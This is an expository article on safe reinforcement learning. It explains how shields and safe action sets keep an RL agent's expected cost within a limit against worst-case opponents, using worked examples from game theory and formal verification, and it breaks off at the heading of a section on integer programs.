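# Safe action sets: restricting a learner to actions that keep expected cost within a limit against any opponent

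## What makes an action safe against every opponent

Safe action sets are used in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. For each situation, the set lists the actions after which the program can still keep its expected harm, or its expected use of some resource, within a fixed limit, even if everything outside its control goes as badly as possible. A component called a shield computes the set and lets the program take any action in it, but blocks all others. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, 2026) describes a shield as an observer that restricts the learner to actions "for which acting safely remains feasible".

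An action that does no harm when the learner takes it is still unsafe if it leads to a situation where the learner can no longer avoid harm. Defining safety exactly requires a model of the learner, the world, and anything else in the world that makes choices.

### The learner and its opponent

The learner, or agent, acts in steps. At each step it observes a state, which is a full description of the situation, such as a car's position, speed and battery charge. It picks an action, then receives a numerical reward that measures progress on the task and incurs a non-negative cost for harm done or resources used. The state changes and the next step begins. The learner's policy is its rule for choosing actions, and gives either one action or a probability for each action. A policy may depend only on the current state or on the whole history.

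In a Markov decision process (MDP), the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the current state and the learner's action. Littman (1994), in *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out that an MDP can therefore include other agents only as parts of the environment with fixed behaviour. A Markov game adds a second player, whose action also affects the next state, the reward and the cost. An MDP is the special case in which the second player has only one action. *Strategy Complexity of Reachability in Countable Stochastic 2-Player Games* traces these games, under the name of stochastic games, to Shapley's work of 1953.

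The second player is the opponent, and to judge safety it is best to assume that it tries to make the cost as high as it can. Few real opponents do, but a policy that keeps its expected cost within the limit against such an opponent also does so against one that is indifferent, clumsy or pursuing another goal.

The learner must then maximise expected total reward while keeping expected total cost at or below a limit, whatever policy the opponent follows. Without the opponent, this problem is a constrained MDP, which *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists among the most popular ways to formulate a safety requirement.

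This only works if the total cost is finite. Discounting ensures this by multiplying a cost t steps ahead by γ^t, for some γ below 1. If no single step costs more than c, the total cannot exceed c/(1 − γ). The other way is to let the game end. *Stochastic Shortest Path Games and Q-Learning* (2014) gives the game a final state in which no further cost arises, and *Planning for Risk-Aversion and Expected Value in MDPs* (2021) assumes that the agent has some policy that reaches the end whatever the adversary does. Without such a policy, an opponent could keep the game going and increase the cost forever. The formulas below are for games that end. With discounting, the future cost in them is multiplied by γ.

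### Worst-case cost-to-go

The worst-case cost-to-go of a state s, written V(s), is the lowest expected future cost that the learner can guarantee from s. It is 0 at the end of the game, and the other values follow by working backwards. Suppose first that the learner moves and the opponent answers, having seen the move. If the learner takes action a and the opponent answers with b, the learner pays c(s, a, b) and the game moves to state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a, b). Then:

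Q(s, a) = max over b of [ c(s, a, b) + Σ P(s′ | s, a, b) · V(s′) ]

V(s) = min over a of Q(s, a)

The sum averages over all possible next states. The opponent picks the response that maximizes the current cost plus the later cost, which gives Q(s, a), the worst-case cost of the action. The learner picks the action with the smallest Q(s, a). In practice, a computer starts from a guess for V and applies the two equations repeatedly until the values settle.

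The safe action set follows in one more line. If the learner's budget in state s is d, meaning that it may still incur an expected cost of d from now on, the set is

A(s, d) = all actions a with Q(s, a) ≤ d.

Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, define the set this way for a setting without an opponent, so their recursion has a minimum and an average but no maximum. They also prove that if V(s) ≤ d, the set contains at least one action, the one that attains the minimum. The same proof works with an opponent. If V(s) > d, the set is empty, and no policy can guarantee the limit from s.

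Suppose a state has two actions. Action A costs 0 and leads to a state whose worst-case cost is 4. Action B costs 1 and leads to a state whose worst-case cost is 1. The total worst-case cost is therefore 4 for A and 2 for B, so only B is safe with a budget of 3. A learner that compared only immediate costs would prefer A. Both actions are safe with a budget of 4, and neither is safe with a budget of 1.5.

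The 4 is not a forecast. It means that some opponent can make the learner pay 4 on average however well the learner plays from there. Against a lazy opponent, A might turn out to cost nothing, and the set forbids it all the same. Choosing B, for its part, does not settle what the learner does next. It has paid 1 and has 2 left, where careful play would need only 1, and the difference is room to explore. (Carrying the budget forward is harder when chance decides the next state, and the shield for unknown probabilities has to solve that problem.)

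### Who moves first

So far we have assumed that the opponent sees the learner's action before responding. This assumption matters a lot, as a very small game shows. Each side picks left or right, the learner has a cost of 1 if the picks match and 0 if they differ, and the game ends.

If the opponent picks second, it matches the learner every time and the cost is 1. Tossing a coin does not help the learner, because the opponent sees how the coin fell. If the learner picks second, the cost is 0. If both pick at once, any single action still has a worst-case cost of 1, because one possible opponent always picks left and another always picks right. But if the learner picks each side with probability one half, every opponent matches it half the time, so the worst-case expected cost is 0.5. A limit of 0.5 therefore rules out both single actions but allows the even mixture. This holds even if the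 opponent knows that the learner is mixing evenly, as long as it does not see the draw before picking.

More generally, a learner that picks left with probability q has a worst-case cost equal to the larger of q and 1 − q, so a limit of 0.6 allows every q from 0.4 to 0.6. When moves are simultaneous, then, the safe action set has to list probability distributions over actions, because a list of single actions can be empty while the limit is perfectly attainable. The recursion changes to match:

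V(s) = min over mixtures π of max over b of Σ π(a) · [ c(s, a, b) + Σ P(s′ | s, a, b) · V(s′) ]

where the outer sum runs over the learner's actions. Littman solves the equivalent problem for reward with a linear program in each state, and notes that games with alternating turns do not need one, because there the learner always has a best policy that never randomises.

Littman's experiments show what can happen when a learner ignores the worst opponent. In his game, two players contest a ball on a four-by-five grid and choose their moves at the same time. Littman trained two policies with ordinary Q-learning, which looks for a single best action in each state, and two with minimax-Q, which looks for the best mixture of actions against the worst opponent. One of the Q-learning policies won 76.3% of its games against a hand-built player. Littman then froze each policy and trained a challenger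 to beat it. Both Q-learning policies lost every game against their challengers, while the minimax-Q policies won 35.0% and 37.5%. In theory they should have won 50%, and Littman attributes the shortfall to training that had not yet converged. These results are about winning rather than cost, but in both cases a good record against the opponents at hand is weak evidence of how a policy will do against the worst one.

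Mixtures also enlarge the safe set when the opponent sees the action, but in a different way. Actions A and B have worst-case costs of 4 and 2, so a learner that takes A with probability p has a worst-case expected cost of 4p + 2(1 − p). This stays within a limit of 3 as long as p is at most one half. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) builds its shield on this principle. The adversary in that paper chooses separately for each action, so the worst-case cost of a mixture is the probability-weighted average of the actions' worst-case costs, and the shield allows every distribution whose average is within the limit. Mixing never gives a lower worst-case cost here than the best single action, but it lets the learner sometimes take an action that would exceed the limit on its own.

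### Three kinds of limit

That result will look wrong to anyone who expects a limit to hold every time. Half the time the learner takes an action whose worst case the budget does not cover. A limit on expected cost permits this, and other limits do not. Three kinds are common:

- never enter a bad state;
- enter a bad state with at most a given probability;
- keep expected total cost at or below a given number.

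The strictest rule is never to enter a bad state. To follow it, a learner must also avoid states that are not yet bad but make a bad one unavoidable, such as driving too fast to stop before a wall. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dual Robustness* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2023) treats physical disturbances as the opponent. It distinguishes the states that currently satisfy the constraint from the robust invariant set, the smaller set of states from which some policy can keep satisfying it forever under any disturbance. From a state outside the smaller set, some disturbance will eventually force a violation whichever policy the learner follows. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (2023) similarly defines safe actions in a Markov game as those that keep the agent out of the unsafe region whatever the adversary does.

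Both rules about bad states are special cases of the limit on expected cost. In a construction from *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (Geibel and Wysotzki, 2011), the game stops with a cost of 1 when it reaches a bad state, and nothing else has a cost. The total cost of a run is then 1 if it reaches a bad state and 0 otherwise, so the expected total cost equals the probability of ever reaching one. A limit of "at most 5%" on that probability becomes "expected cost at most 0.05". Setting the limit to 0 gives the strict rule, because in a model with finitely many states and actions, a probability of zero means that no possible run reaches a bad state. All this holds for every opponent, including the worst one.

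Costs must not be discounted, or a disaster far in the future would count for less than an immediate one. The cost must also be counted only once, however many steps the learner spends in a bad state. Many methods add 1 for every such step, so their expected cost is the expected number of bad steps. Wachi and colleagues show that this number is never smaller than the probability of at least one bad step, so a limit on it is safe but can be far too strict. Suppose a robot has a 5% chance of sliding into a forbidden zone and, once there, needs ten steps to get out. Its expected number of bad steps is 0.5, so a limit of 0.1 on that number rules out its policy, even though a 10% limit on the probability of entering the zone would allow it.

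*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a paper on humanoid and flying robots, accepts that strictness to get a cost that is easy to compute. Over T + 1 steps, the cost is 1 − δ/(T + 1) in each unsafe state and −δ/(T + 1) in each safe one, and the expected total must be at most 0. The total equals the number of unsafe steps minus δ, so the expected number of unsafe steps is at most δ, and therefore so is the probability of entering an unsafe state. With discounting, the true probability can exceed δ by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1 − γ, and a slightly stricter constant removes the excess.

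The reduction does not work in the other direction. A certain cost of 1 and a 1% chance of a cost of 100 have the same expected value, so a limit on expected cost treats them the same. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an electric car whose energy use must stay below its battery charge until it reaches a charger. A limit on expected energy use alone allows a policy that strands the car on a fair share of its trips, but the driver wants actual use never to exceed the charge. The strict rule can express that requirement if the state includes the energy already spent and overspending counts as a bad state, but the model grows with every level of spending it has to record. *Anytime-Constrained Equilibria in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) studies games in which the actual cost must stay within budget at all times, and proves that just finding a policy that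 meets such a limit is NP-hard, even with two directly opposed players. Policies that meet the limit only in expectation can exceed the stricter one by any amount.

### What can play the opponent

The mathematics is the same whatever the opponent represents, and researchers have applied it to several kinds of opponent. The opponent can be an actual rival, such as another player or another robot in the way. It can also be a physical disturbance, such as a gust of wind, a slippery floor or a motor that does not follow commands exactly. Treating the disturbance as hostile means requiring a guarantee that holds even in the worst case. A third kind of opponent represents uncertain probabilities. In a robust MDP, the learner knows only that each transition probability lies in some set, and the model lets an adversary pick the worst member. This adversary is the easiest way to express the requirement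 that the guarantee hold for every probability the data have not ruled out, and it is not meant to describe how nature works.

Corrupted observations differ from other disturbances because the recursion above assumes that the learner knows which state it is in. If the opponent can show it a false state, the learner may look up the safe action set of the wrong state, and the guarantee no longer follows. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of more than sixty tasks, sorts disturbances by whether they affect what the agent observes, what it does, or how the environment responds. Each can be random or adversarial, and the adversarial version is again a two-player game. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise lets an attacker act on any part of the MDP.

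For all four, "every opponent" means every way of choosing among the moves the model allows the opponent. Gu and colleagues, for example, let their adversary fake a state only within a set range around the true one, or shift the robot's parameters only near their normal values. The guarantee does not cover disturbances outside those ranges.

### Restricting actions or penalising cost

The usual alternative to a safe action set is to leave all actions open and subtract a penalty from the reward, some weight λ times the cost. This gives an ordinary learning problem with a single number to maximise, but λ is hard to choose. In the example with A and B, A's worst-case cost is 2 higher than B's. If A earns 10 more reward, a learner that weighs reward against worst-case cost picks A whenever λ is below 5. If A earns 20 more, the threshold rises to 10. Neither threshold depends on the budget of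 3. *Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning*, cited here as *Position* (2025), argues more generally that a coefficient fixes how the objective is traded off against the constraint, so a poor choice means solving the wrong problem, and finding a good one often takes many full training runs. Geibel and Wysotzki add that a large penalty for disasters leaves the remaining risk of one unknown. The safe action set depends only on costs and transitions, so it stays the same when the rewards change.

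Sometimes no choice of weights reliably leads the learner to a policy that meets its requirements. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible in a third place between them. It can do this by choosing between its two available moves with equal probability at every step. If the two requirements are replaced with bonuses for time in each region and one bonus is larger, the best policy never visits the other region. If the bonuses are equal, policies that ignore one region can score as well as the one that meets both requirements, so the learner isn't steered to the right one.

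There is a case for penalties even so. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) proves that if the state also records the cost so far, there is a threshold above which any penalty makes every optimal policy meet the constraint. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues repair their own example by adjusting the weights continually while the agent runs. Both are real guarantees, but one is for a policy that has finished learning and the other is for averages in the long run. Neither covers what the learner does on the way. Methods that tune the weight during training, called Lagrangian methods, often do well in experiments, yet Hamel-De le Court and colleagues object that they cannot guarantee safety at any given time. The survey by Wachi and colleagues bears this out: of the algorithms it lists that learn by interacting with the world under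 a limit on expected cost, only one comes with a proof of safety during training. (An opponent brings further difficulties for penalties, which come up with learning under interference.)

Restricting the actions has two drawbacks. The learner may lose reward, because a set can be sound, meaning that every policy inside it meets the limit, and still forbid many safe policies. Brahmanage and Kumar concede that their sets may do this when chance is involved, while Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove, under mild assumptions, that theirs admit every safe policy. The more serious drawback is that the costs, the transition probabilities and the opponent's possible moves must be known before the learner takes its first step, because the recursion for V uses them. Penalties can be applied without this knowledge.

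## A shield computed from a two-player safety game

Much of this knowledge becomes unnecessary when the limit is zero, because the probability of an outcome no longer matters, only whether it can happen. The opponent can then represent all the uncertainty by picking the worst possible outcome. This gives a game without chance, which a computer can solve exactly. *Correct-by-synthesis reinforcement learning with temporal logic constraints* (Wen, Ehlers and Topcu, 2015) has a program learn using only the actions allowed by the solution of such a game. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) turns the solution into a shield that works with a wide range of learning algorithms.

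### The specification, the abstraction and the game

The shield needs a safety specification, which states what must never happen, and an abstraction, which is a simplified model of how the environment can respond to each action. Alshiekh and colleagues explain both with a 100-litre hot-water tank. A heater keeps the water warm, and its energy use depends on the water level, but the learner is not given this relationship. The learner opens and closes the inlet valve to try to find the way of running the tank that uses the least energy. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds to limit wear.

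They write such rules in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events, with operators such as "always" and "at the next step". They use only safety properties, which are rules whose violations can always be detected after finitely many steps. The valve rule is a safety property, but "the tank will eventually be full" is not, because the tank could still fill after any finite wait. Existing algorithms translate a safety property into an automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads events one at a time and moves to an error state when they break the rule. The automaton for the tank has six ordinary states, which record whether the valve is open or closed and whether it has been that way for one, two, or at least three seconds.

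The abstraction divides the water level into 100 steps of one litre. Each second, between 1 and 2 litres flow in if the valve is open and none if it is closed, and between 0 and 1 litre flows out in either case. The abstraction contains no probabilities, and it omits the heater because energy use doesn't affect whether the tank overflows. It must include everything the real tank can do, but it may also allow behaviour that the real tank never shows.

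Pairing each state of the automaton with each state of the abstraction gives 600 game states. Alshiekh and colleagues add an error state for a broken rule and a "paradise" state for an environment that does something the abstraction excludes. Paradise counts as a win for the learner, because the shield only has to work in environments that fit the abstraction. The learner picks the valve settings, and the opponent picks the water levels from those the abstraction allows. The learner wins if the game never reaches the error state.

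### Deleting states until nothing changes

To solve the game, a computer works out the winning region W, the set of states from which the learner can avoid every bad state forever:

1. Start with W as the set of all states that are not bad.
2. Delete from W every state in which each action has at least one possible successor outside W.
3. Repeat step 2 until a pass deletes nothing.
4. For each state left in W, the safe action set contains the actions whose possible successors all lie in W.

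With a cost of 1 for reaching a bad state, W contains exactly the states whose worst-case cost-to-go is 0.

The game for a tank with only a few levels can be solved by hand. Opening the inlet valve raises the level by 1 or 2, closing it lowers the level by 0 or 1, and the opponent picks the amount. The valve can switch at any time. Suppose levels 1 to 3 are safe and all others are bad.

| Level | Opening leads to | Closing leads to | Safe action set |
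|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 or 3 | 1 or 0 | {open} |
| 2 | 3 or 4 | 2 or 1 | {close} |
| 3 | 4 or 5 | 3 or 2 | {close} |

Every level has an action that cannot leave the safe range, so the first pass deletes nothing and the algorithm stops.

Now suppose that only levels 1 and 2 are safe. At level 1, opening may raise the level to 3 and closing may lower it to 0, so the first pass deletes level 1. Level 2 survives that pass because closing leads to 2 or 1. Once level 1 is deleted, closing is no longer safe at level 2, so the second pass deletes level 2 as well. No safe levels remain, so no policy can keep this tank within its limits against every opponent. From level 2, the opponent needs two moves. It lowers the level to 1, then raises it to 3 if the learner opens or lowers it to 0 if the learner closes.

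A larger tank, in which levels 1 to 4 are safe, gives the learner a choice at level 2, where both actions are safe. The learner must still choose to open at level 1 and to close at levels 3 and 4.

The algorithm keeps exactly the states from which the learner can stay safe forever. In each of these states, the learner has an action that keeps it in W whatever the opponent does. From a state that the algorithm deletes in pass k, the opponent can force a bad state within k moves. *Shielded Analysis* (Hsain and Almuhammadi, 2026) applies the method to the defence of computer networks and points out that if the algorithm deletes the starting state, this proves that no safe policy exists, which a failed training run would not prove. The running time grows in proportion to the number of states and transitions if the program rechecks only the states that lead to one it has just deleted.

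In the 100-litre tank, the shield must intervene early because of the three-second rule. It forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow at 2 litres a second could add 6 litres while nothing flows out. At 3 litres, it forbids closing an open valve, because three seconds without inflow could drain the tank.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that such a shield is sound, meaning that it always allows at least one action and that no sequence of allowed actions breaks the specification as long as the environment fits the abstraction. They also prove that it blocks as little as possible. For each blocked action, they construct an environment that fits both the abstraction and everything observed so far, and in which the action leads to a violation with positive probability, whatever the learner does afterwards. A shield computed from the abstraction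 alone therefore has to block the action, though a more precise abstraction might allow it.

### Why the learner can mix safe actions freely

Learners keep changing their policies, and they explore by acting partly at random. The shield can permit this because the safety of an action depends only on the current game state. Any safe action leads to a state in W, and every state in W has a safe action. In the four-level tank, the learner stays in W even if it opens the valve at level 2 on one visit and closes it on the next, chooses between the two at random each time, or switches between two half-learned policies during a run.

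This freedom depends on the limit being zero. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025), a review by several of the shield's developers, gives an example with four steps. At each step, action A is harmless and action B leads to a bad state with probability 0.1. If the total probability of reaching a bad state must not exceed 0.1, the learner may take B only once. But a shield that only checks whether the learner can still keep its future risk within 0.1 allows B every time, and a learner that always takes B reaches a bad state with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%.

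Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, show that with a limit of zero, the classical shield is safe and lets every safe policy through unchanged. For any limit strictly between 0 and 1, they construct a five-state model in which no shield that sees only the current run can do both. In their example, the limit is one half and the run goes to one of two states with equal probability. Each state has an action that leads straight to disaster. A safe policy can take that action in one of the states but not in both, and a shield that sees the learner about to take it has no information about what the learner would have done in the other state.

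### Offering a list or correcting a choice

A shield can act before or after the learner chooses. A pre-shield gives the learner a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-shield checks the action the learner chose and replaces it if it is unsafe. Both keep the learner inside W, but they affect learning differently.

With a pre-shield, the learner in effect faces an MDP without the unsafe actions. Alshiekh and colleagues show that any algorithm that converges in ordinary MDPs therefore also converges here. The learner generally has to see the shield's state as well as the environment's, since it may need to know, for instance, how long the valve has been open. The learning algorithm must also be able to choose from a restricted list of actions. Könighofer and colleagues note that there are already versions of proximal policy optimization (PPO) and deep Q-learning, two widely used methods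 for training neural networks to act, that can do this.

A post-shield works with any learner, including a policy that has stopped learning. If the shield replaces an action during training, the learner still needs a reward for the action it proposed. Suppose it proposes to open the valve at 95 litres and the shield keeps the valve closed. Alshiekh and colleagues consider two options. The first penalizes the proposal, which discourages it but does not guarantee that the final policy avoids it. The second gives the proposal the reward earned by keeping the valve closed, so the learner has no reason to stop proposing to open it. With either option, the shield has to stay on after training.

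To give the learner more influence, Alshiekh and colleagues also let it rank several actions. The shield picks the highest-ranked safe action, and the learner can then update its estimates for several actions in one step. If none of the ranked actions is safe, the shield picks another, using a rule that must stay fixed for the proof of convergence to hold.

Könighofer and colleagues warn that a carelessly added post-shield can slow exploration and break the link between an action and its reward. They recommend crediting the reward to the action the shield carried out. However, *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a survey with benchmark tests, found that training on the replacement action made learning worse when the shield simply substituted one action for another. This may be because the learner's own policy would rarely have picked the substitute. Adding a penalty for each correction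 worked best in those tests.

The same survey found that restricting the learner to a list of safe actions was easy to implement and performed well with finitely many actions, so a pre-shield is the natural first choice in that case. For continuous actions, such as a steering angle combined with a braking force, the survey reported no efficient general way to restrict the learner to a safe set unless the set is roughly box-shaped.

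### What the original experiments found

Wen and colleagues tested learning inside the winning region with two robots that take turns on a square grid. The learner's robot may move or stay where it is, the other robot must move, and the two must never collide. The learner earns a reward whenever the robots are diagonal to each other, which it has to discover by trial and error. A program first computes all the safe strategies, and the learner then chooses among them with maximin-Q, a variant of Littman's minimax-Q. On a 3-by-3 grid, computing the strategies took 0.1 seconds and learning took 4.3 seconds. On a 10-by-10 grid, they took 300 and 772 seconds. The values learned on a 4-by-4 grid matched the theoretical optimum.

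Another of their experiments measures how much value the learner loses under a more restrictive set. The robot also had to keep returning to one of two cells forever. This requirement is not a safety property, and it has no largest set of winning strategies, because the robot may put off its return for any finite time but not indefinitely. Wen and colleagues therefore limited the number of moves between visits, which turns the requirement into a safety property. On a 3-by-3 grid, raising the limit from 4 to 20 increased the highest learned value from 8.09 to 9.86 and the learning time from 10 to 276 seconds.

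Wen and colleagues' approach does not work with neural networks or other approximate learners. Alshiekh and colleagues removed this restriction by separating the shield from the learner and tested the result on several small tasks.

| Task | What must never happen | Time to compute the shield |
|---|---|---|
| Robot on a 9-by-9 grid | Hitting a wall, or staying on a bomb for more than two steps in a row | 2 seconds |
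| Robot on a 15-by-9 grid | Hitting a wall or a moving opponent | 0.6 seconds |
| Car driving around a block | Hitting a wall | 2 seconds |
| 100-litre water tank | Overflowing, running dry, or switching the valve too soon | Under 1 second |
| Pac-Man in an 18-by-5 maze | Colliding with the ghost | Under 7 seconds |

Another shielded learner played Seaquest, an Atari game in which a submarine picks up divers. The shield made the submarine surface before its oxygen ran out and kept it from surfacing when it had plenty of oxygen and no divers on board.

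The shielded learners stayed within the rules, as the proof guarantees when the abstraction is right. The experiments are therefore more informative about the speed of learning. In most tasks the shield helped. The unshielded car was still crashing when training ended after about 150 episodes, while the shielded car learned faster and never crashed. In the water tank, two standard learning algorithms found the best policy with or without a shield, but much sooner with one. In the Pac-Man task, which appears in the version that Alshiekh and colleagues published in 2018, the shielded learner cleared the maze from the first episode on. In Seaquest, the shield made no difference to performance.

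The results on penalties are less clear. In the 9-by-9 grid, an unshielded learner with a large penalty for unsafe actions never reached the shielded learner's reward, which is evidence against using penalties in place of a shield. In the 15-by-9 grid, Alshiekh and colleagues compared post-shields with and without an additional penalty for corrected actions. Only the learner that ranked three actions and received no penalty found the best route. The benchmark survey reached the opposite conclusion about such penalties, and the better choice probably depends on the task. Alshiekh and colleagues do not state how many training runs each curve represents, so a difference between two learners on one small grid is weak evidence.

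### Hostile drones and ready-made grid worlds

The algorithm has changed little since then, but researchers can now apply it to much larger problems. Könighofer and colleagues write that current methods can handle environments with billions of states, though real applications may need far more. It helps to drop every feature that doesn't affect safety, such as the temperature or a delivery drone's destination.

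In one demonstration, a drone delivers packages among buildings, and the shield is computed as if a second drone were trying to hit it. The learner uses PPO with a pre-shield. Over five runs, it never violated the safety rule, and on average it converged in a fraction of the time an unshielded learner needed. The unshielded learner eventually avoided collisions and earned a similar reward, but only after colliding many times.

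Another demonstration has no second drone, but in each cell the wind has a 5% chance of blowing the learner's drone off course. A shield with a limit of zero has to keep the drone safe even if a gust comes at the worst moment, however unlikely that is, so it made the drone fly all the way around the buildings. Shields that allowed a 3% or 5% risk of a crash within the next 20 steps let the drone fly between the buildings, and it earned a higher final reward.

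A proof that a defender can stay safe also does not establish how well it will perform while doing so. Hsain and Almuhammadi analysed five versions of a network defence problem and proved that in each one a defender can always meet its safety specification. They then trained an attacker and a shielded defender against each other. Two of the versions had nearly identical game structures, but on average 22.7% of computers were uncompromised in one and 80.7% in the other.

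Until recently, users of a shield had to write the model in a specialist language and connect the shield to the learning software by hand. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, automate both steps for MiniGridSafe, a collection of grid worlds. Their software generates the model from the environment's definition. If the environment contains an adversary, the model is a stochastic game (also called a Markov game).

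The software computes the risk of each action, which is the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state after taking it if the learner then acts to minimize that probability and the adversary acts to maximize it. The pre-shield allows every action whose risk is at or below a chosen threshold. A threshold of 0 gives the same sets as the deletion algorithm with chance on the opponent's side, because any outcome with a positive probability counts as possible. If no action meets the threshold, the shield allows those with the lowest risk, and the guarantee no longer holds. Pranger and Könighofer had to add a new solver because the earlier software could not guarantee correct results for stochastic games. A solver that stops too early may underestimate a risk, which could cause the shield to allow an unsafe action.

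In Pranger and Könighofer's adversarial environment, the learner earns 1 for reaching a goal, and loses 1 if the adversary catches it and 0.01 for every step. They ran the learner five times with a shield whose threshold was 0 and five times without a shield. The shielded learner quickly learned to reach the goal and kept clear of the adversary. The unshielded learner, unlike the one in the drone demonstration, never found an effective way to avoid the adversary. Its reward stayed low and the number of catches kept rising. The shield guards against every move the adversary could make, but the adversary here patrols a fixed route, so the test was much easier than the situations the guarantee covers.

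### Who supplies the abstraction

All these results depend on someone writing a correct abstraction. Alshiekh and colleagues call this the main downside of their approach, but argue that it is unavoidable, because if the safe actions depend on the state of the environment, nobody can identify them without at least a rough model. They add that the effort is worthwhile because learning often improves too, and that the model can be coarse. In Seaquest, for example, the learner worked from images of the screen, while the shield needed only the submarine's depth, its oxygen and the number of divers on board.

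Their argument that some model is necessary is convincing, because a learner that must never make a mistake cannot learn by trial and error which actions are mistakes. But the argument does not show whether a particular model is correct. Suppose opening the inlet of the three-level tank sometimes raises the level by 3, but the abstraction omits this. At level 1 the shield still allows only opening, and the level may jump to 4. In the game this counts as paradise, a win for the learner, but the real tank overflows. In another example, from Könighofer and colleagues, a shield can keep the learner out of every state marked "collision" but cannot ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly.

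An abstraction that omits moves the opponent can make gives a false guarantee. Designers can protect against omissions by giving the opponent more moves, but this may leave the learner with fewer safe actions or none. If the abstraction of the three-level tank includes a rise of 3, neither action is safe at level 1. The algorithm deletes level 1 in the first pass, level 2 in the second and level 3 in the third, which leaves no shield. Hsain and Almuhammadi prove that, in general, taking moves away from the opponent can enlarge the winning region but never shrink it.

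MiniGridSafe avoids the problem because the environment and its model come from the same definition. A real water tank has no such definition, and Pranger and Könighofer still call building faithful models "a formidable challenge". Their software must also list every state of the model individually, which limits it to small environments.

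## Allowed actions for a robot that another robot may obstruct

When the limit on expected cost is above zero, a learner can no longer combine safe actions freely, because their costs add up toward the same limit. Dräger, Forejt and colleagues (2015), in *Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems*, therefore choose the allowed actions for all states together, so that the expected total cost stays within the limit whichever allowed actions the learner takes and whatever its opponent does. Their field is formal verification, and the learner in their paper is a controller, such as the software that steers a robot. They want the controller to have several allowed actions in a state because an action may become unavailable while the system runs, or the system's operators may add requirements later.

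### Two robots and four locations

The model is a turn-based stochastic game with finitely many states. Each state belongs to either the learner or the opponent, and the owner of the current state picks the action.

Dräger and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that moves between four locations arranged in a square. It starts in the north-west and has to reach the south-east, and every attempted move costs 1. A second robot can impede its moves east but not its moves south. An impeded move from the north-west fails with probability 0.75, and one from the south-west fails with probability 0.6. After a failed move, the robot stays where it was and can try again.

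The worst opponent impedes every move east. If the robot goes south first, it reaches the south-west in one move. Each attempt to go east from there succeeds with probability 0.4, so the robot needs 1/0.4 = 2.5 attempts on average, and the trip takes 3.5 moves on average. If it goes east first, it needs 1/0.25 = 4 attempts on average and then one move south, for an average total of 5 moves. Without interference, either route takes 2 moves.

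### Every policy inside the set

A multi-strategy gives each of the learner's states a non-empty set of allowed actions. A policy complies with the multi-strategy if it picks only allowed actions. The multi-strategy is sound if every compliant policy keeps the expected total cost within the limit, whatever policy the opponent follows.

With a limit of 5 moves, one sound multi-strategy allows both south and east at the start, only south in the north-east, and only east in the south-west, although the robot could also go north there. The robot may also mix the two routes. For example, if it tosses a coin to choose between them at every visit to the start, its worst-case average is 3.8 moves. No mixture has a worst-case average above 5.

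Dräger and colleagues define compliance for policies that depend only on the current state, but the guarantee also covers a learner that keeps changing its policy. Once the allowed actions are fixed, the worst case is a learner and an opponent that both try to maximise cost, so they can be treated as a single player. In a finite game like this, that player gains nothing from remembering the past. A learner can therefore explore within the set without losing the guarantee, and the next construction relies on this.

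The worst case here is stricter than Q(s, a), the worst-case cost of an action when the learner plays carefully afterwards. If the robot tries east once and then takes the best route from wherever it is, the worst-case average is 1 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 3.5 = 3.875 moves. The multi-strategy also allows the robot to keep trying east, which raises the worst-case average to 5 moves.

With a limit of 4, this difference decides whether the robot may go east. A shield that compared Q with 4 again at every visit would always allow east, and the robot could take 5 moves on average. A sound multi-strategy with a fixed set in each state has to forbid east at the start. This is stricter than necessary, because a set that changed over time could allow one attempt to go east and then only south, which averages 3.875 moves. Allowing two attempts would raise the average to about 4.16, which is over the limit.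 Dräger and colleagues consider only sets that depend on the current state and leave history-dependent sets to future work.

### Penalties for forbidding actions

A sound multi-strategy may allow only one action in each state, so soundness alone does not make it useful. Dräger and colleagues measure permissiveness by assigning each action a penalty for forbidding it, with higher penalties for the actions the designer most wants to keep. The lower the total penalty, the more permissive the multi-strategy. The penalties are used only to compare multi-strategies and need not mean anything else.

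There are two ways to add them up. The static penalty is the sum over all states of the model, including those the learner never visits. The dynamic penalty is the largest expected sum that a compliant learner and the opponent can together produce over the states the learner passes through, counting each state every time the learner visits it.

Two multi-strategies for the robot can have the same static penalty but different dynamic penalties. Suppose the limit is again 5 and every forbidden action has a penalty of 1. The multi-strategy described above forbids only going north from the south-west, so its static penalty is 1. A second multi-strategy forbids going south from the start. The robot then never reaches the south-west, so the multi-strategy can allow everything there, and its static penalty is also 1. The dynamic penalties are 2.5 and 4, because an impeded robot spends an average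 of 2.5 steps in the south-west under the first multi-strategy and 4 steps at the start under the second. The first, which leaves the robot a choice of routes, therefore has the lower dynamic penalty.

The static penalty suits a designer who wants alternative actions available in every state, for instance because parts may fail. With the dynamic penalty, restricting actions in states the learner seldom reaches adds little to the penalty.

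### The integer program

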